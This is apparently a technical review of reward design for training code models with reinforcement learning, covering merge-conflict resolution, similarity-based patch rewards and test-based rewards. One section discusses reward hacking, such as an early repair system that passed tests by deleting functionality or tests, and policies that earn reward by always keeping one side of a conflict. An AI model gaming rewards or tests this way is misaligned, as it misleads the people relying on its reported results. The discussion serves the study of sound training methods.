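*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* includes such baselines and tests newer models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had to resolve every conflict, with up to four retries if their code had basic structural errors. Another model then judged whether each resolution meant the same as the developer's. On conflicts where the two sides' changes were truly incompatible, the judging model accepted 27 of GPT-5.4's 49 resolutions (55%) and 29 of Gemini's 47 (62%).

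These rates are close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's on Merge-Bench, although the newer study allowed differences in wording. The datasets differ and the new sample is small, so the similarity doesn't show that models have stopped improving. Part of the shortfall may come from the judge, which had earlier rejected about a third of the resolutions that people found acceptable.

Two of the study's cases illustrate what a model can learn from a match reward. In a merge conflict from error-prone, a tool that finds mistakes in Java code, both models matched the developer, while four simple strategies (keeping the left side, the right side, the longer side or both sides) failed. Rewarding a match would have reinforced real merging. In a conflict from mybatis-3, a database library, the developer had kept the right side, but both models combined the two sides in a reasonable way. They would have earned nothing,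 while a policy that always kept the right side would have earned the full reward.

### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Schesch and Ernst also fine-tuned a model on the developers' resolutions of the same 3,424 hunks. After normalisation, its output matched the developer's code 44.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for LLMergeJ. They present this difference as evidence for reinforcement learning.

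In some ways, Schesch and Ernst gave fine-tuning an advantage over LLMergeJ. They tried 24 combinations of training settings and kept the one that scored best on the test hunks, so the fine-tuned model's score is probably a little too high. That model could also write answers four times as long. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which is newer than LLMergeJ's starting model and which they consider more capable.

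The different starting points also make the result harder to interpret. LLMergeJ reasoned before it answered, while the fine-tuned model had learned only from finished resolutions, so the 14-point gap combines the effects of the training method, the base model and the reasoning. A cleaner comparison would apply both methods to the same reasoning model, with fine-tuning on examples of reasoning that led to a match. Schesch and Ernst mention that possibility but didn't test it.

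Part of the gap also comes from how often each model attempted a resolution. The fine-tuned model left 19.2% of the conflicts in place, even though its training examples were all resolutions. When it attempted one, it matched the developer 55% of the time, compared with 62% for LLMergeJ. If it had made attempts as often as LLMergeJ with the same 55% success rate, it would have matched on about 52% of all hunks, closing roughly half of the gap. That estimate is generous, since the conflicts it left in place were probably harder.

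More data might also help fine-tuning. Campos Junior and Murta tested MergeGen, a merge model that learns from developers' resolutions, with a set of 20,728 Java conflicts. About 80% of the set was for training, which is nearly five times as many training examples as Schesch and Ernst used. Fine-tuned models also don't always trail commercial ones as they did on Merge-Bench. On the C conflicts that aagit tested, Patchpal, a model fine-tuned for merging, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 63.3% to 55.2% in exact matches. Patchpal hadn't seen these conflicts in training, but scores vary with the prompt and context, according to the README.

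Schesch and Ernst also argue that GRPO doesn't favour any one of several valid resolutions, but it does once a rollout matches the developer's. Suppose that developers put import A before import B in 60% of similar conflicts and the other way round in 40%, for no reason visible in the code. Fine-tuning minimises its loss by giving the two orders probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A policy trained on exact matches that puts A first with probability *x* earns, on average,

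$$0.6x + 0.4(1 - x)$$

The expected match reward is highest when *x* = 1, so training pushes the policy to put A first every time. A match reward can therefore narrow a model's answers more than fine-tuning does. For a tool that offers one resolution, choosing the most common form is sensible. It also raises the match rate to 60%, compared with 52% for drawing the order at random in the developers' proportions. Some of GRPO's lead could come from this concentration on common forms.

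### When leaving the conflict pays

The 0.1 reward for leaving a conflict in place is meant for conflicts whose resolution nobody could predict. Schesch and Ernst argue that most attempts to resolve such a conflict will earn 0, so GRPO will favour the rollouts that leave it in place. The arithmetic supports this for groups where no rollout matches the developer's resolution. If twelve of sixteen rollouts earn 0 and four earn 0.1, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. The failed attempts then get an advantage of −0.58, and the rollouts that leave the conflict in place get +1.73.

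Those are the same advantages that a reward of 1 for leaving the conflict would produce, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the general effect: the division can magnify very small differences in reward into advantages of around one. But a single match changes the picture:

| Rollouts in the group of 16 | Advantage of an exact match | Advantage of leaving the conflict | Advantage of different code |
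|---|---|---|---|
| No matches, 4 left, 12 different | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 match, 4 left, 11 different | +3.81 | +0.05 | −0.37 |
| 2 matches, 4 left, 10 different | +2.62 | −0.15 | −0.46 |
| 4 matches, 4 left, 8 different | +1.72 | −0.42 | −0.65 |

With two matches, the update already makes leaving the conflict less likely.

In terms of average reward, an attempt is worthwhile if

$$p + 0.5q > 0.1$$

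where *p* is the probability of reproducing the developer's text and *q* the probability of matching it only after normalisation. A 10% chance of an exact match is enough to break even, as is a 20% chance of a normalised one. For the import example, this means that the model should leave the conflict only if even the most common form has less than a 10% chance of being the developer's.

GRPO's division raises that threshold, because groups without a match push strongly towards leaving the conflict, while groups with one or two matches barely affect the choice. If every group contained twelve attempts and four rollouts that left the conflict, the pushes towards attempting and leaving would balance at an exact-match probability of about 18% instead of 10%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a related bias for rewards of 1 or 0, where GRPO weights an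 improvement on a task with success rate *p* by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This weight is 4.6 at a success rate of 5% and 2 at 50%.

Omitting the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, would restore the 10% threshold. But this can cause trouble when a reward adds several terms, as LLMergeJ's does. *GDPO* (2026) reports training a small model to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and for format. Without the division, average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76% to zero.

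Even an 18% threshold is low, and the results show little sign of the caution that Schesch and Ernst predicted. Among the hunks on which the model failed to match the developer, it left the conflict in place for 82% before training and only 14% after. Some of these hunks may have been predictable ones that the model got wrong, but unpredictable conflicts should be concentrated among them.

The low threshold explains much of this. A model with a 30% chance of matching earns more reward on average by trying, even though seven in ten attempts will fail. The model also has to recognise which conflicts are unpredictable. If it can't, always trying is a good rule, because most of its attempts earn something by the end of training.

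The signal for leaving a conflict alone also fades as the model does it less often. If the model leaves the conflict alone in 5% of rollouts, 44% of groups of sixteen contain no example of it. If no attempt in such a group matches the developer's solution either, the resolution rewards are all zero, and the model can't learn from that group that it should have left the conflict alone.

### What a wrong merge costs

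Whether more attempts are an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong ones do. Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, expect a wrong merge to cost much more than an unresolved one. Git shows the developer exactly where a conflict is and what each side changed, whereas a wrong merge may surface later as a failing test that someone has to trace back. They call the ratio of the two costs *k* and define a tool's benefit as

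$$1 - \frac{\text{unresolved} + k \times \text{wrong}}{\text{all merges}}$$

A tool that resolves everything correctly scores 1, and one that resolves nothing scores 0. Rankings can depend heavily on *k*, the penalty for a wrong merge relative to an unresolved one. Spork, a merge tool for Java, ranked first when the two were penalized equally (*k* = 1), but second to last when a wrong merge was penalized about twice as much. Nobody had measured *k*, and the team left that to future research.

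For Merge-Bench, Schesch and Ernst state the cost differently. They argue that if a bad resolution is twice as bad as a correct one is good, every model they tested does a programmer more harm than good. That corresponds to *k* = 3, because a wrong merge also forgoes nothing that an unresolved conflict would have saved: it costs as much as the unresolved conflict plus twice the benefit of a correct merge. Counting normalised matches as correct and all different code as wrong gives these net benefits per 100 hunks:

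| Model | Wrong merge costs as much as a correct one gains | Wrong merge costs twice as much | Share of "different code" that must be correct to break even at twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +28.4 | −5.7 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | +23.6 | −4.0 | 5% |
| LLMergeJ | +23.4 | −12.1 | 11% |
| Grok 4 | +21.8 | +3.9 | Already positive |
| o3 Pro | +19.2 | −15.9 | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | +8.6 | −27.5 | 25% |

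Grok 4 is a counterexample to the claim. It matched the developer's solution less often than the other commercial models in the table, but it made fewer mistakes because it left 42.4% of the conflicts unresolved. Its result is negative only if identical text is the only thing counted as a benefit.

The larger problem is that "different code" includes correct code with renamed variables, reordered imports or any other harmless difference that normalisation doesn't remove. If just 11% of LLMergeJ's non-matching merges were correct, it would break even at twice the cost. It seems likely that at least 11% were, since the developers whom Svyatkovskiy and colleagues interviewed accepted a non-matching suggestion for 54% of the conflicts. The rate would be lower with one suggestion instead of up to three, but it would have to be far lower to fall below 11%.

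The harm from a wrong merge also depends on how people use the tool. Synthmerge inserts the model's resolution beside the original conflict and leaves the developer to approve it. A developer who notices a bad suggestion loses only the time spent reading it. An agent that merges without review could do much more damage.

Schesch and Ernst note that a higher reward for leaving conflicts in place would make the model more cautious, but they report results only for a reward of 0.1. If a wrong merge does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, the matching reward for leaving the conflict is *c*/(1 + *c*), or 0.67 when the harm is twice the benefit. A reward of 0.1 corresponds to harm that is only a ninth of the benefit, so they trained LLMergeJ under a much milder assumption about wrong merges than the one they used to assess it.

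If the reward for leaving a conflict unresolved were raised to 0.67, the model would earn more by returning the conflict than by writing the developer's code without the developer's comment, a normalised match that earns 0.5. Raising the reward for a normalised match as well would solve that, but correct code in a different form would still earn 0. A model that resolved a kind of conflict correctly nine times out of ten, but matched the developer's wording only half the time, would learn to leave conflicts of that kind unresolved.

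### Can a model cheat a text comparison?

Schesch and Ernst say their method is free of the weaknesses that let models exploit tests. They define reward hacking as raising the reward at the expense of real usefulness. GenProg, an early program-repair system, made failing tests pass mostly by deleting functionality or tests, or by fitting particular inputs. LLMergeJ had no tests to exploit, and it couldn't see the developer's resolution or change the program that compared the texts. Apart from the gaps in normalisation, it could earn a full or half reward only by writing the developer's code.

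Comparing a model's output with the developer's resolution has an advantage over tests that the model can edit or satisfy with a special case. But a model that always keeps one side of a merge conflict can still earn the reward often, and it discards someone's work without warning wherever the developer combined both sides. The comparison also can't distinguish a resolution the model worked out from one it remembered. Schesch and Ernst point out that the conflicts don't appear as text in the repositories, but say the resolutions are almost certainly in commercial models' training data.

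The reward can also rise while usefulness falls, even if the model never cheats. Per 100 hunks, training added 45.5 matches and 20.1 pieces of code that differed from the developer's. If all the differing code is wrong, training made the model more useful only if a wrong merge does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the harm is greater, a developer would have been better off with the untrained model, which left most conflicts alone. That limit rises as more of the differing code is correct, but a text comparison can't measure how much of it is.

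## Does partial credit for similar code help?

LLMergeJ could learn from a match reward because it already matched the developer on 13.4% of test conflicts before training. Exact matches are rarer for bug fixes, so many groups of attempts would receive only 0s, and the policy would learn nothing from them. A similarity reward avoids this by giving each attempt partial credit for what it has in common with the developer's patch. Models trained this way repair more bugs, but the reward measures similarity to one patch, and some wrong patches are more similar to it than correct ones.

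### How SWE-RL scores a patch

The approach began with SWE-RL, which Meta released in February 2025. Wei and colleagues gave the model an issue and the relevant code, and asked for reasoning followed by a set of edits. Each edit consisted of a file name, the lines to replace and the new lines. An answer in the wrong format received a reward of −1. Any other answer received a reward from 0 to 1, equal to the similarity between its changes and the developer's.

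The similarity comes from difflib, a module in Python's standard library. Difflib first finds the longest unbroken stretch that two texts share. It then repeats the search in the text to the left of that stretch and in the text to the right, and continues until nothing more matches. According to the documentation of Python, the basic method is older and slightly more elaborate than an algorithm that Ratcliff and Obershelp published in the late 1980s. If the matching stretches contain *M* characters and the two texts together contain *T*, the score is

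$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. The calculation takes little compute, and Python's *SequenceMatcher Objects* describes how a program can analyse one text in advance and then compare many others with it. That suits GRPO, which compares a group of attempts with the same reference solution.

Suppose the developer's line is `return a+b`, where both values are numbers. It has ten characters, as do these two attempts:

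| Attempt | Matching stretches | *M* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return b+a` (correct) | `return` with the space after it, then one character | 8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| `return a-b` (wrong) | `return a`, then `b` | 9 | 18/20 = 0.9 |

The first attempt gives the right answer for every pair of numbers but gets the lower score. Difflib counts only matching stretches that appear in the same order in both texts, so once it matches one of the three characters in `a+b`, it can't match either of the others.

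Larger rearrangements lose more credit. If a model writes the two imports from the earlier merge example in the opposite order to the developer's, difflib matches `import logging` but not `import json`, which comes before the matched line in one version and after it in the other. The ratio is 28/52, or 0.54, even though the order normally makes no difference to the program.

Real patches also contain text that raises every score. A patch usually lists the lines it removes, so two patches that replace the same faulty line share that line, even if their replacements differ. If the developer and both attempts above were replacing `return a*b`, and the comparison included the removed line, the correct attempt would score 0.91 and the wrong one 0.96.

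### From scores to updates

The absolute scores matter less than how they rank the answers within a group. Early in training, many answers have the wrong format. Suppose a group contains the developer's line, the wrong `return a-b`, the correct `return b+a` and one badly formatted answer. The rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and −1, and the advantages are +0.70, +0.58, +0.45 and −1.73. The update makes all three well-formatted answers more likely, including the wrong one, so the model mostly learns the format.

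Later in training, when nearly every answer has the right format, rewards differ only by similarity. Suppose none of four attempts reproduces the developer's line. Two are the incorrect `return a-b`, which earns 0.9, and two are the correct `return b+a`, which earns 0.8. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is only 0.05 here, so the wrong attempts get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1, which trains the policy to prefer the bug.

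An exact-match reward would have given all four attempts 0 and left the policy unchanged. Partial credit nearly always produces an update, even when no attempt in the group is right. The update is useful only if attempts more similar to the developer's solution are usually better. This may well be true in practice, because a patch that edits the right function and calls the right methods shares more text with the developer's than one that edits the wrong file. The reward is least reliable among attempts already close to the reference solution.

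### What SWE-RL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. The trained model resolved 41.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up set. At the time, this was the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

That figure describes a whole system. The model picked the files that seemed relevant, then wrote 500 candidate patches for each issue. It also wrote tests meant to reproduce the reported bug, and the system used test results to choose one patch. The evaluation therefore relied heavily on running code, even though the training reward never required it.

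These scores are now out of date. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025) describes an Nvidia model with a fifth as many parameters as SWE-RL's. It resolved 43.1% of the issues in a single attempt, and 53.8% when tests helped to choose among several patches. The strongest current models resolve most of the benchmark, so SWE-RL's results are now useful mainly for comparing training methods.

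For that purpose, a simpler test is more informative. Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that the developer had changed and let it write one patch, without using tests to choose among candidates:

| Model | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 before training | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 34.8% |

Much of the sixfold rise from 5.4% to 34.8% comes from learning the format rather than getting better at repairing bugs. Before training, the model wrote a valid edit for only 12.2% of the issues, so it couldn't have resolved more than that however well it understood the code. Of those valid edits, 44% resolved the issue. After either kind of training, more than 95% of answers were valid, and about 36% of the similarity-trained model's valid answers resolved the issue.

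The untrained model probably managed a valid edit more often on short, easy fixes, so its 44% was measured on an easier set of issues than the trained model's 36%. The drop therefore doesn't mean that training made the model worse at repair, but the comparison also can't be used to measure how much repair skill the reward added.

The comparison with fine-tuning is better, because both trained models had learned the format. The difference is 5.2 percentage points, or 26 of 500 issues. Wei and colleagues also tested the models on five kinds of task outside issue fixing, such as mathematics and general language understanding. Reinforcement learning improved results on these tasks, whereas fine-tuning made them worse on average. A model that had learned only to imitate the wording of patches would be unlikely to improve at mathematics, so reinforcement learning evidently strengthened a more general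 reasoning ability.

### When only an exact match counts

To test whether partial credit mattered, Wei and colleagues repeated the training with a stricter reward: 1 for a patch identical to the developer's, 0 for any other correctly formatted patch and −1 for a wrong format. The average reward rose to about zero and stayed there. The model almost never reproduced a developer's patch, and it repaired fewer issues than the model rewarded for similarity.

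An average near zero also means that formatting errors had become rare, since each one would have lowered the average and there were few matches to offset it. The model therefore still learned the format from the stricter reward. But that reward gave no signal for groups in which every answer was valid and none matched. Partial credit gave a signal for those groups, and the resulting gain is the most direct evidence that a model can learn something about repair from similarity to the developer's patch.

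Exact matches are rare in other data too. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on security fixes from projects that were absent from the training data, and every model matched the developer's fix less than 5% of the time. The older fine-tuned models matched eight to ten times as often when functions from the same projects were in both the training and test data. A high match rate can therefore reflect familiarity with a project's coding conventions.

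The main weakness of the reward, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge, is that it compares sequences of characters and ignores what the code does. This may discourage the policy from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different. They didn't measure how often this happened. The 34.8% comes from running the benchmark's tests, which accept many such solutions, so it shows that the reward helped overall, but not how many more issues the model would have resolved if every correct patch had earned full credit.

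### Comparing structure as well as text

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce that weakness by comparing the structure of two programs as well as their text. They trained a model to repair vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker can exploit) in C and C++ functions. Few of these functions came with a working build or tests, so a reward based on running the code wasn't practical. Their reward is the average of four scores, each from 0 to 1, and code that a parser can't read earns 0.

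The token score is BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It splits the attempt and the reference solution into tokens, calculates the shares of the attempt's single tokens, pairs and longer runs that also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of those shares. It also penalises attempts that are too short. Suppose the reference is `return a + b` and BLEU uses only single tokens and pairs. The correct attempt `return b + a` has the same four tokens but no pair in common, so it scores 0. The wrong attempt `return a - b` shares three of its four tokens and one of its three pairs, `return a`, so it scores √(0.75 × 0.33) = 0.5.

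The syntax-tree score is the share of the reference solution's subtrees that also occur in the attempt. The tree for `return a + b` has four subtrees if we count each name as one: `a`, `b`, the sum and the whole statement. Both attempts contain `a` and `b` but not the sum `a + b`, so each scores 0.5. If the comparison ignored names, `return b + a` would earn full marks, but so would the incorrect `return a + a`.

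The data-flow score is based on which values feed into which others. The returned value depends on `a` and `b` in the reference solution and in both attempts, so each attempt scores 1. The wrong line `return a + a` would score 0.5, because `b` has no effect on the result.

The control-flow score compares the possible paths through two programs. Each statement is a point in a graph, with arrows to every statement that can run next. Comparing two graphs exactly takes too long during training, so Yang and colleagues used a faster method, the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. It gives each point a label, then repeatedly adds the labels of neighbouring points, so after a few rounds each label describes a small region of the graph. Two programs score highly if their graphs contain similar numbers of the same labels. The example has only one statement and no branches, so both attempts score 1.

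| Score against `return a + b` | `return b + a` (correct) | `return a - b` (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0 | 0.50 |
| Syntax tree | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Data flow | 1 | 1 |
| Control flow | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The wrong version still scores higher. The two structural scores that rate the correct version as equivalent to the developer's solution also rate the wrong version as equivalent, because replacing a plus with a minus doesn't change the paths or dependencies. The ranking therefore depends on how similar the text is.

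A real fix in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, shows what the combined reward gains and what it can miss. A function used a pointer called `descr->fields` without checking that it pointed to anything. The developer added a check that began `if (descr->fields == nullptr)`. Yang and colleagues' model wrote `if (!descr->fields)`, which means the same, and returned an error with a slightly different message. Difflib would give the model's condition 0.75. The control-flow score would reflect that both patches add the same early exit, so the combined reward would give the model's patch more credit than a text comparison does. But if the model had written `!=` in place of `==`, the function would have rejected every valid pointer and accepted null ones. Difflib would give that condition 0.97, and its control-flow graph would have the same shape as the developer's.

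The syntax-tree and data-flow scores also don't penalize unnecessary code. They measure only how much of the reference solution the attempt contains, so a patch with the developer's check and five unnecessary ones could still get full marks on both. BLEU and the control-flow score would lower its total reward only somewhat. Human reviewers later found that excessive checks were a common fault in the model's imperfect patches, though the reward may not be the cause, since models often write over-cautious code anyway.

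### How much the structural scores added

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on explanations and patches from a stronger model, then applied GRPO in stages, first with BLEU alone as the reward, then with all four scores, and finally with training examples ordered from simple to complicated fixes. Switching from BLEU to all four scores raised the main result by 7.67%, and ordering the examples raised it by another 2.97%.

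Both gains are relative increases in CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines matching tokens with matching syntax trees and data flow. The final model scored 36.13% on BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities. Together, these figures imply that the richer reward raised CodeBLEU from about 32.6% to 35.1%, or 2.5 percentage points.

This is weak evidence of better repairs. CodeBLEU is largely made up of quantities included in the richer reward, so training on them should raise it whether or not more patches work. Training with the richer reward also started from the model already trained with BLEU, so part of the gain may come from the extra training. A fairer test would be to train two copies of the same model for equally long, one with each reward, and then run their patches.

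Nobody ran the patches, but four people with experience in security and C++ reviewed 309 of them. They rated how closely each patch's meaning matched the developer's, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the trained model and for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Rating | SeCuRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5: the same logic | 31 | 19 |
| 4: very similar, implemented differently | 24 | 31 |
| 3: partly right, or with superfluous code | 124 | 104 |
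| 1 or 2: unusable as a draft | 130 | 155 |

Yang and colleagues count patches rated 3 or above as workable drafts, which gives their model, SeCuRepair, 58% and GPT-4o 50%. Most of that lead comes from partial fixes, since only 55 of SeCuRepair's patches (18%) and 50 of GPT-4o's (16%) were rated 4 or 5. The structural scores were meant to encourage correct fixes with a different implementation. A rating of 4 best fits such fixes, and SeCuRepair had fewer 4s than GPT-4o. The review compared complete systems and included no version trained on BLEU alone, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

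A test with renamed variables is more encouraging. When Yang and colleagues replaced one local variable's name with a random string, the CodeBLEU score of VulMaster, an older fine-tuned repair model, fell by 14.75%, while SeCuRepair's fell by 3.39%. SeCuRepair evidently depended less on familiar names. But the two systems have different base models and training, and the full reward still includes BLEU, which penalises any name the developer didn't use.

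### Replacing the text score with a model's opinion

Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison of rewards. They wanted to avoid running code during training, because that requirement had limited earlier work to about 10,000 different tasks. Their reward gives 1 to a patch identical to the developer's, 0 to an attempt that leaves the code unchanged and −1 to one that can't be parsed. For any other patch, they asked Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whether it was semantically similar to the developer's, and used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the reward.

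Such a score could, in principle, rate `return b+a` near 1 and `return a-b` near 0, which none of the measures above can do. Yang and colleagues ruled out model judges for their task, citing research in which models often failed to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Kimi-Dev's task was easier because it was given the developer's patch.

To compare the two kinds of score, Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model, once with Kimi-Dev's score and once with the text similarity that SWE-RL used. They also tried each with a cut-off that turned any score below 0.5 into 0. They then tested every copy four times on SWE-bench, first with the files that needed changing and then with the top four files that a search had found:

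| Reward | Right files: average resolved | Right files: resolved at least once in four | Searched files: average resolved | Searched files: resolved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text similarity, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Kimi-Dev's score | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
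| Kimi-Dev's score, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

All four rewards raised the average, by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points with the right files and by 2.4 to 3.5 with files found by search. These gains are far smaller than SWE-RL's, mostly because the starting model already knew the format and could resolve about 40% of the issues. They are a better estimate than SWE-RL's of how much a similarity reward adds to a competent model.

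Kimi-Dev's semantic score beat plain text similarity by 0.4 points with the right files and by 1.1 points with files found by search. On 500 issues, those gaps average two issues and between five and six issues, respectively. When Wang and colleagues kept Kimi-Dev's score and changed only the maximum length of the training prompts, the average with the right files ranged from 42.8% to 44.1%, a wider spread than between any two rewards in the table. The semantic score's advantage is small enough that a second training run could plausibly reverse it.

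### Why low similarity scores can mislead

Wang and colleagues concluded from the cut-off experiment that text similarity scores below 0.5 are unreliable. Discarding them improved all four results for text similarity, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The same cut-off didn't consistently help Kimi-Dev's score, which suggests that a low semantic score still carries useful information about a patch.

Low text scores mislead, perhaps because GRPO tends to magnify small differences in reward. Suppose four attempts look little like the developer's patch and score 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The differences might come only from the length of a variable name. The advantages are still +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as if some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. With the cut-off, all four rewards are 0 and the policy doesn't change.

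The cut-off removes noise among dissimilar patches, but it also gives no credit to correct fixes that look very different from the developer's. The reordered imports, which score 0.54, would barely qualify for credit. The cut-off also doesn't penalize wrong patches that closely resemble the developer's fix, so `return a-b` still scores 0.9.

Text similarity also shaped this training before reinforcement learning began. To choose examples for fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues had another model attempt each task, usually eight times. They put a task in the fine-tuning set if at least four attempts scored above 0.5 for similarity to the developer's patch, and reserved harder tasks for reinforcement learning if at least one attempt had some similarity. For their largest source of data, they kept every attempt that scored above 0.5. This filtering could therefore remove correct but unusual solutions,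 which a semantic reward applied later couldn't restore.

### Close to the answer, but wrong

All these rewards measure how close code is to one answer, whether in its characters, its structure, or its meaning as judged by another model. Measures based on text and structure can score buggy code highly, because a bug is often a tiny departure from correct code. A 500-character patch with one wrong character has a difflib ratio of 0.998, while a correct patch with a different design may score below 0.5.

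The original faulty code can be more similar to the developer's solution than a correct repair is. The function `larger` from the first section returned the smaller of two numbers until the developer reversed a comparison sign. Compared as whole functions, the unrepaired code has a similarity of 0.98 to the developer's version, while the model's correct repair, which kept the sign and swapped the two results, has 0.94. A policy trained on that score would get more reward for leaving the bug in place. SWE-RL avoids this by comparing only the changes, and Wang and colleagues' reward has a separate rule that gives unchanged code 0. Neither precaution helps with a patch that edits the right line incorrectly.

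A semantic score could catch that kind of error, but it still depends on the developer's choices. In the earlier example of a page that crashed when a course had no scores, the developer's patch printed 0 and an alternative printed "no scores yet". Both resolve the issue, but a model comparing their meaning would correctly classify them as different, and the alternative would earn little credit.

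The same difficulty arises when researchers use similarity to evaluate models. In *CONGRA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2024) tested six language models on 44,948 merge conflicts. They considered exact matching too sensitive to programming style, so they accepted a resolution if it scored above 80% on any of three measures. The first is based on edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The second, winnowing, compares selected short fragments of the two texts, and the third compares numerical representations of their meaning.

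By edit distance alone, `return a-b` is 90% similar to `return a+b` and counts as a correct resolution. `return b+a` is exactly 80% similar and misses the threshold, though it might still pass on another measure. Because one high score is enough to pass, adding measures can only make the criterion more lenient.

The criterion gives high scores. Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 82.9% on Java conflicts, whereas the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the developer on only 62.5% of Merge-Bench's Java conflicts after normalisation. The two sets of conflicts differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the criterion alone. Some of the extra resolutions that Zhang and colleagues accepted were surely correct, but their figures don't show how many were only near misses.

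The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. On Python conflicts, Llama3-8B had a higher average edit similarity than the much larger DeepSeek-V2 (0.71 against 0.67), but a lower similarity in meaning (0.66 against 0.83). Llama3-8B scored slightly higher under the combined criterion, with 75.8% against 75.1%.

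## Do the developer's tests accept other correct solutions?

A single test can rank the correct `return b+a` above the faulty `return a-b`, which no measure of text or structure does reliably. A test that calls the function with 2 and 5 and checks for 7 accepts `return b+a`, which gives 7, and rejects `return a-b`, which gives −3. This is the main argument for rewarding a patch by its test results. The developer's solution still influences the reward, though, because the same developer usually wrote the tests, often in the same pull request.

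### From test results to a reward

To score an attempt, a program takes the project as it stood before the fix, applies the model's patch, and runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, give a rule that amounts to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{u \in U} V(C', u) = |U| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *C*′ is the patched code, *U* contains both sets of tests, and *V* is 1 for a test that passes and 0 for one that fails. The sum is the number of tests that pass, and the patch earns 1 only if all of them do. If an issue has two fail-to-pass and 60 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that passes 61 of the 62 earns 0, the same as a patch that passes none.

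In this kind of training, the model usually works as an agent that searches the project, edits files, runs commands and decides when to submit. It can write and run its own tests, but trainers normally hide the tests that determine the reward.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained with this reward and no prior fine-tuning. Together AI, a cloud company, and its partner Agentica started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and used about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, leaving out projects that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. To save time, they ran only a selected sample of each task's tests and stopped after five minutes, whereas the official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30. A patch earned 0 if it failed any of these tests or ran out of time. Over 200 training steps, the model went from resolving 23% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt to resolving 42%.

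Song and colleagues first fine-tuned a model of the same size on successful attempts by stronger models, and it reached 57.8% on the same benchmark. Reinforcement learning with test results as the reward then raised its score to 61.4%, which is 18 more issues solved. Both teams used the same kind of tests for the reward and for measuring progress, so part of each gain could come from the models getting better at predicting what developers' tests check.

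The two teams disagree about how to handle attempts that run out of time or steps. Together AI left them out of the update because an agent may stumble on a working patch without realising it and then edit files at random, and a reward would reinforce those edits too. Song and colleagues found that about 20% of attempts early in training hit these limits, and that 24.3% of those had already resolved the issue. They therefore submitted the unfinished work automatically and gave it half the reward if it passed.

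Their version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, their advantages are +0.83, +0.17, −0.5 and −0.5, so the update still reinforces the unfinished but correct patch that earned 0.5. If the other three attempts all earn 1, the same patch has an advantage of −0.5.

Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, also reward patches that pass only some of the tests. Their agent creates new training tasks for itself, based on records of its earlier attempts, and earns

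$$r = \lambda_1 \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests pass}] + \lambda_2 \frac{f}{F} + \lambda_3 \frac{p}{P}$$

where *f* of the *F* fail-to-pass tests and *p* of the *P* pass-to-pass tests succeed, and the λs are weights. In the example with 62 tests, a patch that repairs one of the two failures and breaks nothing earns λ₂/2 + λ₃. Unchanged code earns λ₃, because the pass-to-pass tests succeed without any repair.

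Xiao and colleagues standardise each of the three parts of the reward within the group before adding them, which largely cancels their weights. When they standardised the total instead, as ordinary GRPO does, the final model resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified rather than 50.4%. They take this as a sign that separate scores help the model learn from partly correct patches. But the comparison appears to change only how the parts are combined, so it doesn't show how the model would have done without partial credit.

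### Tests written alongside the fix

Suppose that the developer who repaired the course page, which crashed for a course with no scores, moved the calculation into a new function:

```
def mean_or_zero(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores) if scores else 0
```

The pull request also adds a test:

```
from grades import mean_or_zero

def test_no_scores():
    assert mean_or_zero([]) == 0
```

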